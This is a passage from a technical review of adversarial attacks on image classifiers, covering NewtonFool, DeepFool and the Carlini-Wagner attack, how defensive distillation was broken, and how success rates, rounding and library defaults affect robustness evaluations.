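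The algorithm as printed does not check for a new label, but runs for a fixed number of steps and returns their sum. In the example, it would continue after the label changed until class 0 had a probability of one third, and the total change to the input would grow from 0.681 to 0.784, or about 15%. If a step took $p$ below $1/C$, $p - 1/C$ would be negative and the next step would raise $p$ again. The printed algorithm therefore tends to settle at a probability of $1/C$, and a user who wants a smaller change has to add a stopping rule. The algorithm also does not keep pixel values in the valid range.

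Jang and colleagues describe an extension for several classes at once. The attacker chooses one set of classes whose probabilities should fall below a threshold and another set whose probabilities should rise above a second threshold. Each class contributes one linear equation like the one above, and the attack takes the shortest $d$ that satisfies all of them. The attack would be targeted if the second set contained a single class. They did not implement the extension, so all their results are for the basic version.

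### The original experiments

Jang and colleagues attacked two small convolutional networks whose architecture came from the CleverHans library of Papernot and colleagues. They trained one on the MNIST digits and the other on GTSRB, a set of colour photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. In each of ten runs, they drew 50 images of every digit, 5,000 in total. They also drew 20 images per run from each of six traffic sign classes with varied shapes and colours, 1,200 in total.

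| | MNIST digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 94.14% | 86.12% |
| Successful attacks | 5,000 of 5,000 | 1,200 of 1,200 |
| Average confidence before | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| Average confidence after | 0.400 | 0.245 |
| $1/C$ | 0.1 | 0.023 |

Confidence here is the probability of the class the network originally predicted. The perfect success rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength, since neither network had a defence and the total change had no limit. The MNIST network's accuracy is also low, as networks of this kind commonly reach about 99%, and a network that makes more mistakes may have boundaries closer to its test images. As with DeepFool, a success on an image that the network already misclassifies may restore the correct label. If the samples included such images at the networks' overall error rates, this could apply to about 6% of the digits and 14%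 of the signs.

Much of the drop in confidence that Jang and colleagues stress comes with any change of label, because a class that is no longer the most probable can't have a probability above one half. DeepFool isn't designed to produce low confidence, yet it takes class 0 from 0.844 to 0.455 in the three-class example. A fair test would compare the two attacks' final confidences on the same images, but Jang and colleagues report these figures only for NewtonFool. The averages also remain well above $1/C$. The most likely explanation is that the experiments stopped soon after the label changed, although the printed algorithm has no such rule.

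### Measuring image quality without pixel distances

The paper's second aim was to find better ways to measure whether a change is visible. Jang and colleagues objected that attacks had been judged by the quantity they were designed to minimise, such as the L2 distance, so they used three tools from computer vision instead.

Three measures compare the altered image with the original. The first uses the Canny edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. An altered image should have about as many edges as the original. The second uses the Fourier transform to split the change into coarse and fine patterns. It discards the patterns that are coarse both horizontally and vertically and takes the L2 norm of the rest. The third is the L2 distance between the two images' histograms of oriented gradients, which summarize the directions in which brightness changes in each part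 of a picture.

NewtonFool was compared with DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. For the fast gradient sign method, perturbation sizes were tried separately on each image, and the first that worked was used. This is fairer than the original DeepFool experiments, which used the same size for every image. The table shows the lowest and highest class averages, and lower is better in every row.

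| Measure | Fast gradient sign | JSMA | DeepFool | NewtonFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra edges, signs | 2.8–7.5 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.3–1.4 | 0.2–1.4 |
| Fourier, digits | 10.4–20.5 | 36.6–50.3 | 5.1–10.3 | 4.6–9.6 |
| Fourier, signs | 15.1–50.8 | 55.0–79.9 | 4.4–9.7 | 3.5–9.0 |
| Gradient histogram, digits | 0.34–0.50 | 0.44–0.85 | 0.39–0.86 | 0.37–0.83 |
| Gradient histogram, signs | 0.64–1.13 | 0.42–0.99 | 0.56–0.96 | 0.48–0.81 |

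NewtonFool's clearest advantage over DeepFool is in the Fourier measure, where its average was lower for all ten digits and all six signs, by 7% to 20%. This measure is also the closest of the three to an ordinary distance. The L2 norm of a complete Fourier transform equals the L2 length of the change, apart from a constant factor, so the measure amounts to the L2 length of the change without its coarse patterns. NewtonFool can do better here than DeepFool, which is designed to find the shortest L2 change, because DeepFool's last step can go well past the boundary, while NewtonFool's can overshoot by no more than 1% of the image's length.

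The edge counts are weaker evidence. For the signs, NewtonFool's average count was 0.03 to 0.54 edges closer to the original than DeepFool's, while counts varied between images with a standard deviation of five to seven. For the digits, Jang and colleagues set the detector's thresholds high enough to filter out small noise, which makes it insensitive to the faint changes under study. The fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and NewtonFool all left the digit counts almost unchanged. Average counts can also hide changes, because an edge lost from one image cancels an edge gained in another.

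The measures also disagree about the other attacks. JSMA had the worst Fourier result on every sign, but the best gradient histogram result on three of them, and it tied with NewtonFool on a fourth. The fast gradient sign method was best on nine of the ten digits by gradient histogram and worst on all six signs by edge count. There is no way to tell which measure is right without a test on human viewers. Jang and colleagues call their choice a first step and suggest that paid online volunteers could help weight the measures.

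### The claim of a 49-fold speed-up

The paper's main claim about speed is that NewtonFool is up to 49 times faster than DeepFool. That figure comes from one class of traffic sign, for which DeepFool averaged 41.78 seconds per image and NewtonFool 0.85. The ratio was between 24 and 45 for four other signs. It was about 139 for the remaining one, but DeepFool's times for that sign averaged 119 seconds with a standard deviation of 1,097, so a few extreme cases must have dominated the average. On the digits, NewtonFool was between 1.4 and 3.3 times as fast as DeepFool.

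DeepFool needs a gradient for every class in each pass, 43 for a sign and ten for a digit, while NewtonFool needs only one. This explains much of the difference between the two datasets. The code of ARES, another library of attacks, includes a note that the need for a gradient per class makes DeepFool applicable only to tasks with few classes. NewtonFool takes shorter steps and so tends to need more passes, which would explain why its advantage on the digits was well below tenfold.

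A DeepFool user can avoid most of this computation by considering fewer classes. Foolbox considers only the ten most likely by default, and according to its documentation, a small number is usually sufficient and much faster. If DeepFool's running time is proportional to the number of gradients, using ten classes instead of 43 would reduce the 49-fold advantage to about 11-fold. This estimate is rough because leaving out classes can also change the path and the number of passes.

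Jang and colleagues ported the public DeepFool code to CleverHans, and their version took 3.5 to 7.6 seconds per digit on a server with a GPU. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had needed 0.11 seconds or less on a laptop, though for different MNIST networks. Some of the time Jang and colleagues measured may therefore be due to the software rather than the DeepFool algorithm.

Jang and colleagues describe their DeepFool baseline as linearising the softmax probabilities rather than the logits. In the three-class example, that version would take a first step of 1.72 towards class 2 instead of 0.6 towards class 1. If their code followed their description, some of NewtonFool's advantage in image quality may come from being compared with a weaker version of DeepFool.

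The paper cites Carlini and Wagner to support testing defences with a variety of attacks, but its comparison leaves out their attack, which had appeared a year earlier. Jang and colleagues also did not test any adversarially trained networks. Their experiments are therefore evidence that NewtonFool is a fast attack on two small undefended classifiers and that its changes are about as small as DeepFool's.

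## How the Carlini-Wagner attack trades distance against misclassification

DeepFool and NewtonFool choose each step for its effect on the classifier's output, and neither goes back to shorten the total change. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 minimises two things together: the total change and a penalty for not yet fooling the classifier. For the L2 distance and a target class $t$, the attacker solves

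$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of $t$, and it is zero once $t$ scores at least as high. The constant $c$ sets how much squared distance the attacker will accept to reduce $f$ by one. The penalty replaces the condition that the label must be $t$, which either holds or doesn't and so provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

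Szegedy and colleagues had also combined a squared distance with a penalty, but their penalty was the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the choice of penalty the only difference between the two formulations. Carlini and Wagner also used a different minimisation method.

Carlini and Wagner set the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to zero in most of their experiments. With $\kappa = 5$, the penalty keeps falling until the target class's logit is at least 5 higher than every other class's. This requires a larger change to the image, but makes the altered image more likely to fool a second network.

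Carlini and Wagner tested only targeted attacks. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, give the untargeted penalty, which measures the lead of the true class $y$ over its strongest rival:

$$f(x') = \max\left(z_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

### The three-class example

Let class 1 be the target, and let $s$ be the distance the image has moved straight towards it. Class 0 leads class 1 by $3 - 5s$, so with $\kappa = 0$ the objective is

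$$s^2 + c\,\max(3 - 5s,\ 0)$$

Up to the boundary at $s = 0.6$, increasing $s$ raises the distance term at a rate of $2s$ and lowers the penalty at a rate of $5c$. The two rates are equal at $s = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, the attack stops at $s = 0.25$ and fails because class 0 still leads by 1.75. With $c = 0.24$, it stops at $s = 0.6$, the same answer as DeepFool's exact projection. Any larger $c$ also gives 0.6, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and only the distance term is left.

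The two classes are tied at that point. DeepFool lengthens the change by 2% to break the tie, while the Carlini-Wagner attack returns the image closest to the original among those it tried that received the target label. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 would move the stopping point to 0.8, where class 1's logit is higher by 1.

If class 2 is the target, the boundary is 1.0 away and $c$ has to be at least 1. An attacker who runs both targets and keeps the closer result still gets 0.6. With the untargeted penalty, the attack ends 1.0 from the original image instead of crossing the nearer boundary. Class 2 is the strongest rival at the start, so gradient descent moves straight towards it, and it stays the strongest throughout. DeepFool avoids this mistake because it compares distances to the boundaries instead of logits.

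### Searching for c

The smallest workable $c$ was 0.24 for one target and 1 for the other. For a deep network the attacker can't calculate this value in advance, so Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search. Suppose the attacker starts at 0.001, multiplies $c$ by ten until an attack succeeds, and then keeps trying the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success. Against class 1, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail and 1 succeeds. The next five values are 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.241, of which only 0.2125 fails. Each of these nine tries requires a full minimisation.

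A needlessly large $c$ does no harm in the linear example, but in a deep network it makes the penalty dominate the early steps. Those steps then follow the direction in which $f$ falls fastest, regardless of how much distance they add. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best achieved with any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

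### Where the answers part on curved boundaries

On the curved boundary where the lead is $3 - 5s - 2s^2$, DeepFool returned 0.612 instead of 0.5. The Carlini-Wagner objective has its minimum at 0.5 for any $c$ above 1/7. If a step carries the image past the boundary, the penalty drops to zero and the distance term pulls the image back, whereas DeepFool never corrects an overshoot.

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool also change the image in different directions. When the Carlini-Wagner attack converges to a point where the boundary is smooth, the gradients of the distance term and the penalty point in opposite directions. The total change is then parallel to the gradient difference at that point, so it meets the boundary at a right angle, which DeepFool's changes often don't.

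A right angle doesn't prove that the change is the shortest, because a local minimum satisfies the same condition. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggest starting gradient descent from several random points around the original image, each no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties on 1,000 MNIST cases. The table gives the average L2 distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

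| Penalty | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target probability | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Gap between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
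| Gap between logits, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The short distances in the second and third rows are misleading because the averages include only successful attacks, and these penalties succeeded mainly on the easy cases. Among the penalties that always succeeded, the plain difference between logits gave the smallest changes. The logarithm of the target probability came close, although its printed formula must contain a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

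A penalty on the probability fails because the softmax function is nearly flat when a network is confident. Suppose all the logits in the three-class example are ten times as large. Class 0 then leads class 1 by $30 - 50s$, and class 1 starts with a probability of about $10^{-13}$. If the penalty is the shortfall of that probability from 0.5, gradient descent can get through the flat region only if $c$ exceeds about 3 billion. Near the boundary the probability rises steeply, and with the same $c$ the penalty's gradient is about 30 billion times as large as the distance term's. No single $c$ keeps the two terms in balance. With a penalty on the gap between logits, $c = 0.024$ is enough because the gap shrinks at a constant rate of 50.

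Carlini and Wagner checked that real networks behave this way. Along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. With the shortfall penalty, the average $c$ was $10^6$.

Carlini and Wagner give the same reason for the long distances with cross-entropy, but it is less convincing here because the logarithm cancels most of the flatness. In the original example, $-\log p_1$ initially falls at a rate of 4.8, nearly the same as the logit gap's 5. Cross-entropy has a different weakness because it keeps falling after the label has changed. Along the direction to class 1, an attack using cross-entropy with $c = 1$ stops at 0.78, and only a $c$ of about 0.45 gives 0.6.

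### Keeping pixel values in range

The attack also has to return a valid image. Clipping each pixel value after every step disturbs optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective instead can leave a value stuck outside the range, where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner therefore write the altered image in terms of a new variable $w$, which can take any value:

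$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w$ is. But values near 0 or 1 change slowly with $w$. A small change in $w$ moves a value of 0.99 only a twenty-fifth as far as it moves a value of 0.5.

With the logit gap as the penalty, using tanh to keep pixel values in range and clipping them after every step gave similar average distances for a random target, 3.47 and 3.41. Clipping inside the objective gave a larger average distance, 4.11.

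The optimiser is Adam, which sets a separate step for each coordinate using running averages of that coordinate's gradient and squared gradient. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good results but took longer. In 92% of cases, Adam was within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) instead describes a version that uses gradient descent and searches for a suitable step size at each iteration.

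### Versions for other distances

The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, whatever the size of each change. It has no useful gradient, so the L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed. It then permanently restores the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution to its original value and runs the L2 attack on the rest, starting from the previous solution. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 version returns the last successful solution.

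The L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent reduces the first while the second grows, and then the two swap roles. The L-infinity version avoids this by penalising every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attack lowers it by 10% and continues from the current solution. (The formula as printed penalises only increases in pixel values; a working version has to use the absolute value of $\delta_i$.)

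Chen and colleagues extended the attack to the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Their elastic-net attack, EAD, minimises

$$c\, f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

and reduces to the Carlini-Wagner problem when $\beta = 0$. The L1 term favours changes to fewer pixels. The tanh substitution works poorly with it. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distance only from 22.5 to 22.3. EAD instead takes a gradient step, moves every pixel value back towards its original by $\beta$, and fully restores any value within $\beta$ of the original. With this method the same increase in $\beta$ lowered the L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6, while the L2 distance rose from 1.95 to 2.40.

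### Distances and success rates against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The table covers only undefended networks and gives the average distance for the easiest wrong class. The attack finds that class by trying every target, or 100 random targets on ImageNet.

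| Distance and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity, iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| L0, Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0, best version of JSMA | 17 | 20 | not run |

With no limit on distance, every attack that ran succeeded on every image. DeepFool's L2 changes were 1.6 to 5 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, and part of the CIFAR-10 gap may come from how the distances were averaged. Their CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate. If the Carlini-Wagner average includes zero distances for the images the network already got wrong, and DeepFool's does not, leaving them out would raise the Carlini-Wagner average from 0.17 to about 0.21, still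 a quarter of DeepFool's.

The gap between attacks is smaller for L-infinity distance. In Carlini and Wagner's own table, the iterative gradient sign method, a forerunner of PGD, does better than their attack on CIFAR-10, although they state that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks had a clearer advantage when the target class was difficult to reach. With a random target class, the one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while all three Carlini-Wagner versions succeeded every time. For the least likely class on ImageNet, the L2 version needed an average distance of 2.22, about seven times the distance for the easiest class.

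### How the attack defeated defensive distillation

The paper's main test was against defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a year earlier. The developer first trains a network using a softmax function that divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

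The developer then replaces the training labels with this network's probabilities, so an untidy 7 might be labeled 60% 7 and 40% 1. A second network with the same architecture trains on these labels at the same temperature. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, allowing it to alter at most 112 pixel values. They attacked 100 images from each dataset, with nine targets per image. At $T = 100$, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. They also found that the gradients JSMA relied on had almost vanished, with an average size below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 before distillation. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and less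 sensitive to small changes.

Carlini and Wagner give a different explanation. During training, the second network has to match its labels after dividing its logits by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times as large. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided and stay large. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With logits this large, the softmax probabilities round to 0 and 1, and their gradients round to zero. NewtonFool had no direction to follow for the same reason when the three-class logits were 100 times as large.

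With those logits, the Carlini-Wagner objective becomes $s^2 + c\,\max(300 - 500s, 0)$. The attack still reaches the boundary at $s = 0.6$ when $c$ is at least 0.0024, and the binary search can find such a value.

The method of Szegedy and colleagues failed because of the rounding, and Carlini and Wagner made it work again by giving it the logit penalty. Dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the loss also worked. They say DeepFool failed for the same reason, but this can apply only to a version that linearises the softmax probabilities instead of the logits.

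Rounding doesn't explain every failure. A version of JSMA that uses logits also failed, because it gives every logit equal importance. It may skip a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same change raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15, and distillation magnifies such differences. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

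Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded on every image against networks distilled at $T = 100$. Distillation raised the average L2 distance for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the benefit as marginal, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled. They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and found almost no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05), even though JSMA's success rate fell sharply over the same range.

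Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation a second time without using the defended network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. Few transferred at $\kappa = 0$, but the success rate rose with $\kappa$ and reached 100% at $\kappa = 40$. Transfer between two undefended networks needed a $\kappa$ of only about 20. Chen and colleagues used the same set-up, but success peaked at nearly 88% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, at $\kappa = 40$, and at nearly 99% for EAD, at $\kappa = 50$. They also found that success can drop if $\kappa$ is too large, because the optimiser may no longer find an image that reaches the required confidence.

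### Computation and settings

Carlini and Wagner compared their penalties using 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for one image and one target and 1.8 million for all nine wrong digits. Chen and colleagues used the default settings of nine values of $c$ with 1,000 iterations each, or 9,000 in total, whereas DeepFool usually needs only a few passes. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

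The L-infinity version can take even more computation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes a search for MNIST over eight values of $c$ and 30 thresholds, with up to 2,000 iterations per combination, or 480,000 in all. Because the search takes so much computation, the paper limits the attack to 100 test images.

Users therefore often reduce the number of iterations. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) reports nine values of $c$ with 100 iterations each. The CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues suggests fixing $c$ to save time, which removes the search over $c$.

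Too few iterations or a badly chosen step size can make the attack fail or return a larger change than necessary. Suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 in the three-class example. With $c = 0.3$, the image takes 80 steps to cross the boundary. An attacker who stops after 50 may conclude that the attack failed and raise $c$, even though 0.3 is large enough. With $c = 10$, two steps move the image a distance of 0.99, far past the boundary at 0.6, and each later step shortens the change by only 2%. After ten steps, the distance is still 0.84.

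Adam adjusts its own step sizes, but the attack's results still depend on the initial learning rate and the number of iterations. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* had to set the initial learning rate to $0.01/c$ and calls this critical for success. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), adversarial training seemed to help MNIST networks with two-valued weights considerably when the attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations, but by 1,000 iterations the benefit was within random error.

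The same sensitivity affects comparisons between attacks. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps, and shortened the Carlini-Wagner attack so that its whole search over $c$ would fit. No version of it was among the five best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It was among the five worst L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, where it scored 62.5% for optimality and failed on about 14% of the images. These rankings reflect a small budget, roughly a two-hundredth of the steps Carlini and Wagner used when they compared penalties.

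## What a success rate measures

DeepFool, NewtonFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack do not limit how much they can change an image. Without a limit, a 100% success rate is possible against any classifier that uses more than one label, because the attacker could keep changing the image until it showed something else. The classifier's label would change at some point, but by then the true class may have changed too. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the distance between the original and altered images, instead of the success rate, for attacks with no limit.

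If an attack with no limit on perturbation size scores below 100%, its search has failed on the remaining images. A score of 100% doesn't show how much the attack had to change the images. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. They found a median L2 distance of 3.24 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.15 with their own attack. Relying on the Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have made the network seem almost three times as robust as it was.

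### Limits, medians and curves

Let $d_i$ be the distance at which an attack fools the classifier on image $i$, and count a failure as infinitely far. The success rate at a limit $\epsilon$ is the share of the $n$ attacked images with a distance no greater than $\epsilon$:

$$\text{success}(\epsilon) = \frac{\#\{i : d_i \le \epsilon\}}{n}$$

The median distance is the limit $\epsilon$ at which the attack fools half of the images. Robust accuracy equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy when $\epsilon$ is zero and falls as $\epsilon$ grows.

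The distances in this table are invented. Attacks A and B both fooled the same classifier on the same ten images, all of which it had labelled correctly before the attacks.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

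With no limit on the length of the change, both attacks have a 100% success rate. With a limit of 0.5, A succeeds on seven of the ten images and B on four, so robust accuracy is 30% under A and 60% under B. With a limit of 1.0, A succeeds on eight images and B on all ten. A's changes have a lower median length than B's (0.35 against 0.6) but a higher mean (0.60 against 0.57), because two of them are very long.

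Keeping the shorter of the two attacks' distances for each image leaves only image 10 above 0.5, so robust accuracy at that limit falls to 10%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image calculation. Using only the attack with the best overall rate would have given 30%.

A single run of a minimal-perturbation attack gives the whole curve of success rate against perturbation limit. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) count how many DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner perturbations are no larger than each limit. For a fixed-limit attack such as PGD, they search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds on each image. They tested 15 attacks on 16 models and found that one defence can be more robust than another at one limit but less robust at a different one.

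The ranking of attacks can also change with the size of the perturbation allowed. *SDM* (2026), which proposes an attack of the same name, includes a test on a defended classifier for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 61.6% of images and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on 59.6%. APGD was ahead at all five larger limits, up to 24/255. In L2 distance, the Carlini-Wagner attack levelled off at 89.0%, while APGD reached 99.96% at the largest limit, 3.0. Adversarial examples therefore existed within that limit for almost every image, but the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to find one for about a tenth of the images.

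### Stored images and fresh attacks

Researchers can test a retrained classifier on stored adversarial images made against its earlier version, or run a fresh attack that uses the new version's gradients. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) did both in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their CIFAR-10 network was initially 92.37% accurate, and DeepFool fooled it 99% of the time. They then retrained it on the 50,000 original training images plus 50,000 DeepFool images.

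The retrained network correctly classified 90.13% of 10,000 stored DeepFool test images, close to its 92.02% accuracy on ordinary ones. But when the researchers ran DeepFool afresh on the retrained network, it again fooled the network 99% of the time. They repeated the experiment with the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, aimed at the class the network considered least likely, and with TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, on which their network was about 72% accurate.

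| Dataset and attack | Success before retraining | Accuracy on stored images | Success of a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99% | 90.13% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.80% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 92.82% | 90.24% | 44.72% |
| TinyImageNet, DeepFool | 99% | 71% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 70% | 99% |

(For the last row, the paper's text gives 71.3% on stored images instead of 70%.)

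The three-class example shows how both results can hold at once. DeepFool's image ended 0.612 from the original, just past the boundary at 0.6. If retraining moves that boundary to 0.65, the classifier labels the stored image correctly, but a new DeepFool attack stops at 0.663 and succeeds. Accuracy on stored images rises from zero to 100%, although the shortest distance to the boundary grows by only 8%.

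This effect may not require training on the stored images, because any second network has slightly different boundaries. Carlini and Wagner found that few of their images transferred to a distilled network when the confidence parameter $\kappa$ was zero. Thakur and colleagues report no control network retrained on ordinary images alone, so it is unclear how much of the 90.13% is due to the DeepFool images.

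The paper attributes the fresh attacks' success to their access to the new gradients. But the fast gradient sign method had the same access, and its success rate fell by half. The paper attributes this drop to the method's simplicity. Another likely reason is that the method could change each pixel value by at most 0.07, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack had no such limit. The paper doesn't report how far either attack moved the images, so the unchanged 99% success rate could hide a gain in robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' fine-tuning test could detect such a gain because it measured distances.

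Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining is an easy defence, because few real attackers have continuous access to a network's gradients. Their evidence is one attack that adds the same pattern to every picture. Retraining cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 13%. This evidence does not cover an attacker who trains a similar network and uses that one to develop the attack.

Adversarial training with PGD generates new adversarial examples throughout training, so moving a decision boundary just past the current examples is not enough to keep the training loss low. The loss stays low only if the boundaries move outside the pixel limit or if PGD can no longer find the adversarial examples that remain within it. Running a different kind of attack on the trained classifier helps to tell which has happened.

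### Rounding to whole pixel values

Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores each one as one of 256 levels. Saving the altered image rounds each value to the nearest level, which restores any value that moved by less than half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0–1 scale. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.0018, so rounding removes the whole change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' improved version of DeepFool produced changes this small, with a median of 0.09.

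Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, ran into this problem with an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% on the 9,276 test images the network had classified correctly, but they found that rounding "essentially reverts the attack". They left the Carlini-Wagner images unrounded and rounded those from the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. Rounding barely weakens these two attacks because they changed pixel values by whole levels, up to three. Accuracy was 17.2% under the fast gradient sign method and 0.5% under the iterative version.

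Carlini and Wagner described the loss from rounding as slight. They repaired it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the network. According to Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Carlini and Wagner based their judgement on MNIST images. This may explain the disagreement, because their average L2 change for the easiest target, if spread evenly across the image, is about 12 levels per value on MNIST but only 0.8 of a level on CIFAR-10.

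Bu and colleagues tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that rounding images to whole pixel values lowered the success rate of 14. The rate fell by more than 50 percentage points for eight of these tools, and in an extreme case from 100% to 10%. Only one of the 14 had settings that avoided the problem. Bu and colleagues had a stake in this finding because they were proposing an attack that works directly with whole pixel values, but anyone can check the effect by saving an adversarial image and classifying it again. Rounding should matter less against adversarially trained classifiers, since fooling them generally takes larger changes.

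### Software defaults and iteration counts

The amount of computation in a Carlini-Wagner attack can vary greatly between papers. Steinberg and Munro kept the defaults of the CleverHans library, which allow five values of $c$ with up to 1,000 iterations each, or 5,000 in total, compared with the 200,000 in Carlini and Wagner's test of penalties. The ART library's defaults are ten values with ten iterations each, or 100 in total. ART also searches for a step size, so its iterations are not directly comparable with the others, but the attack is still short.

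Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, list ART's defaults beside settings they adjusted by hand. They ran the attacks on 100 X-ray images of bone fractures, against a classifier with about 99% accuracy. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they doubled the number of $c$ values to 20 and raised the starting value from 0.01 to 0.1, but kept ten iterations for each value. For DeepFool, they raised the maximum number of passes from 100 to 500. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 83% of the images and DeepFool on 99%. Since neither attack had a pixel limit, the Carlini-Wagner attack probably failed on some images because its search was short.

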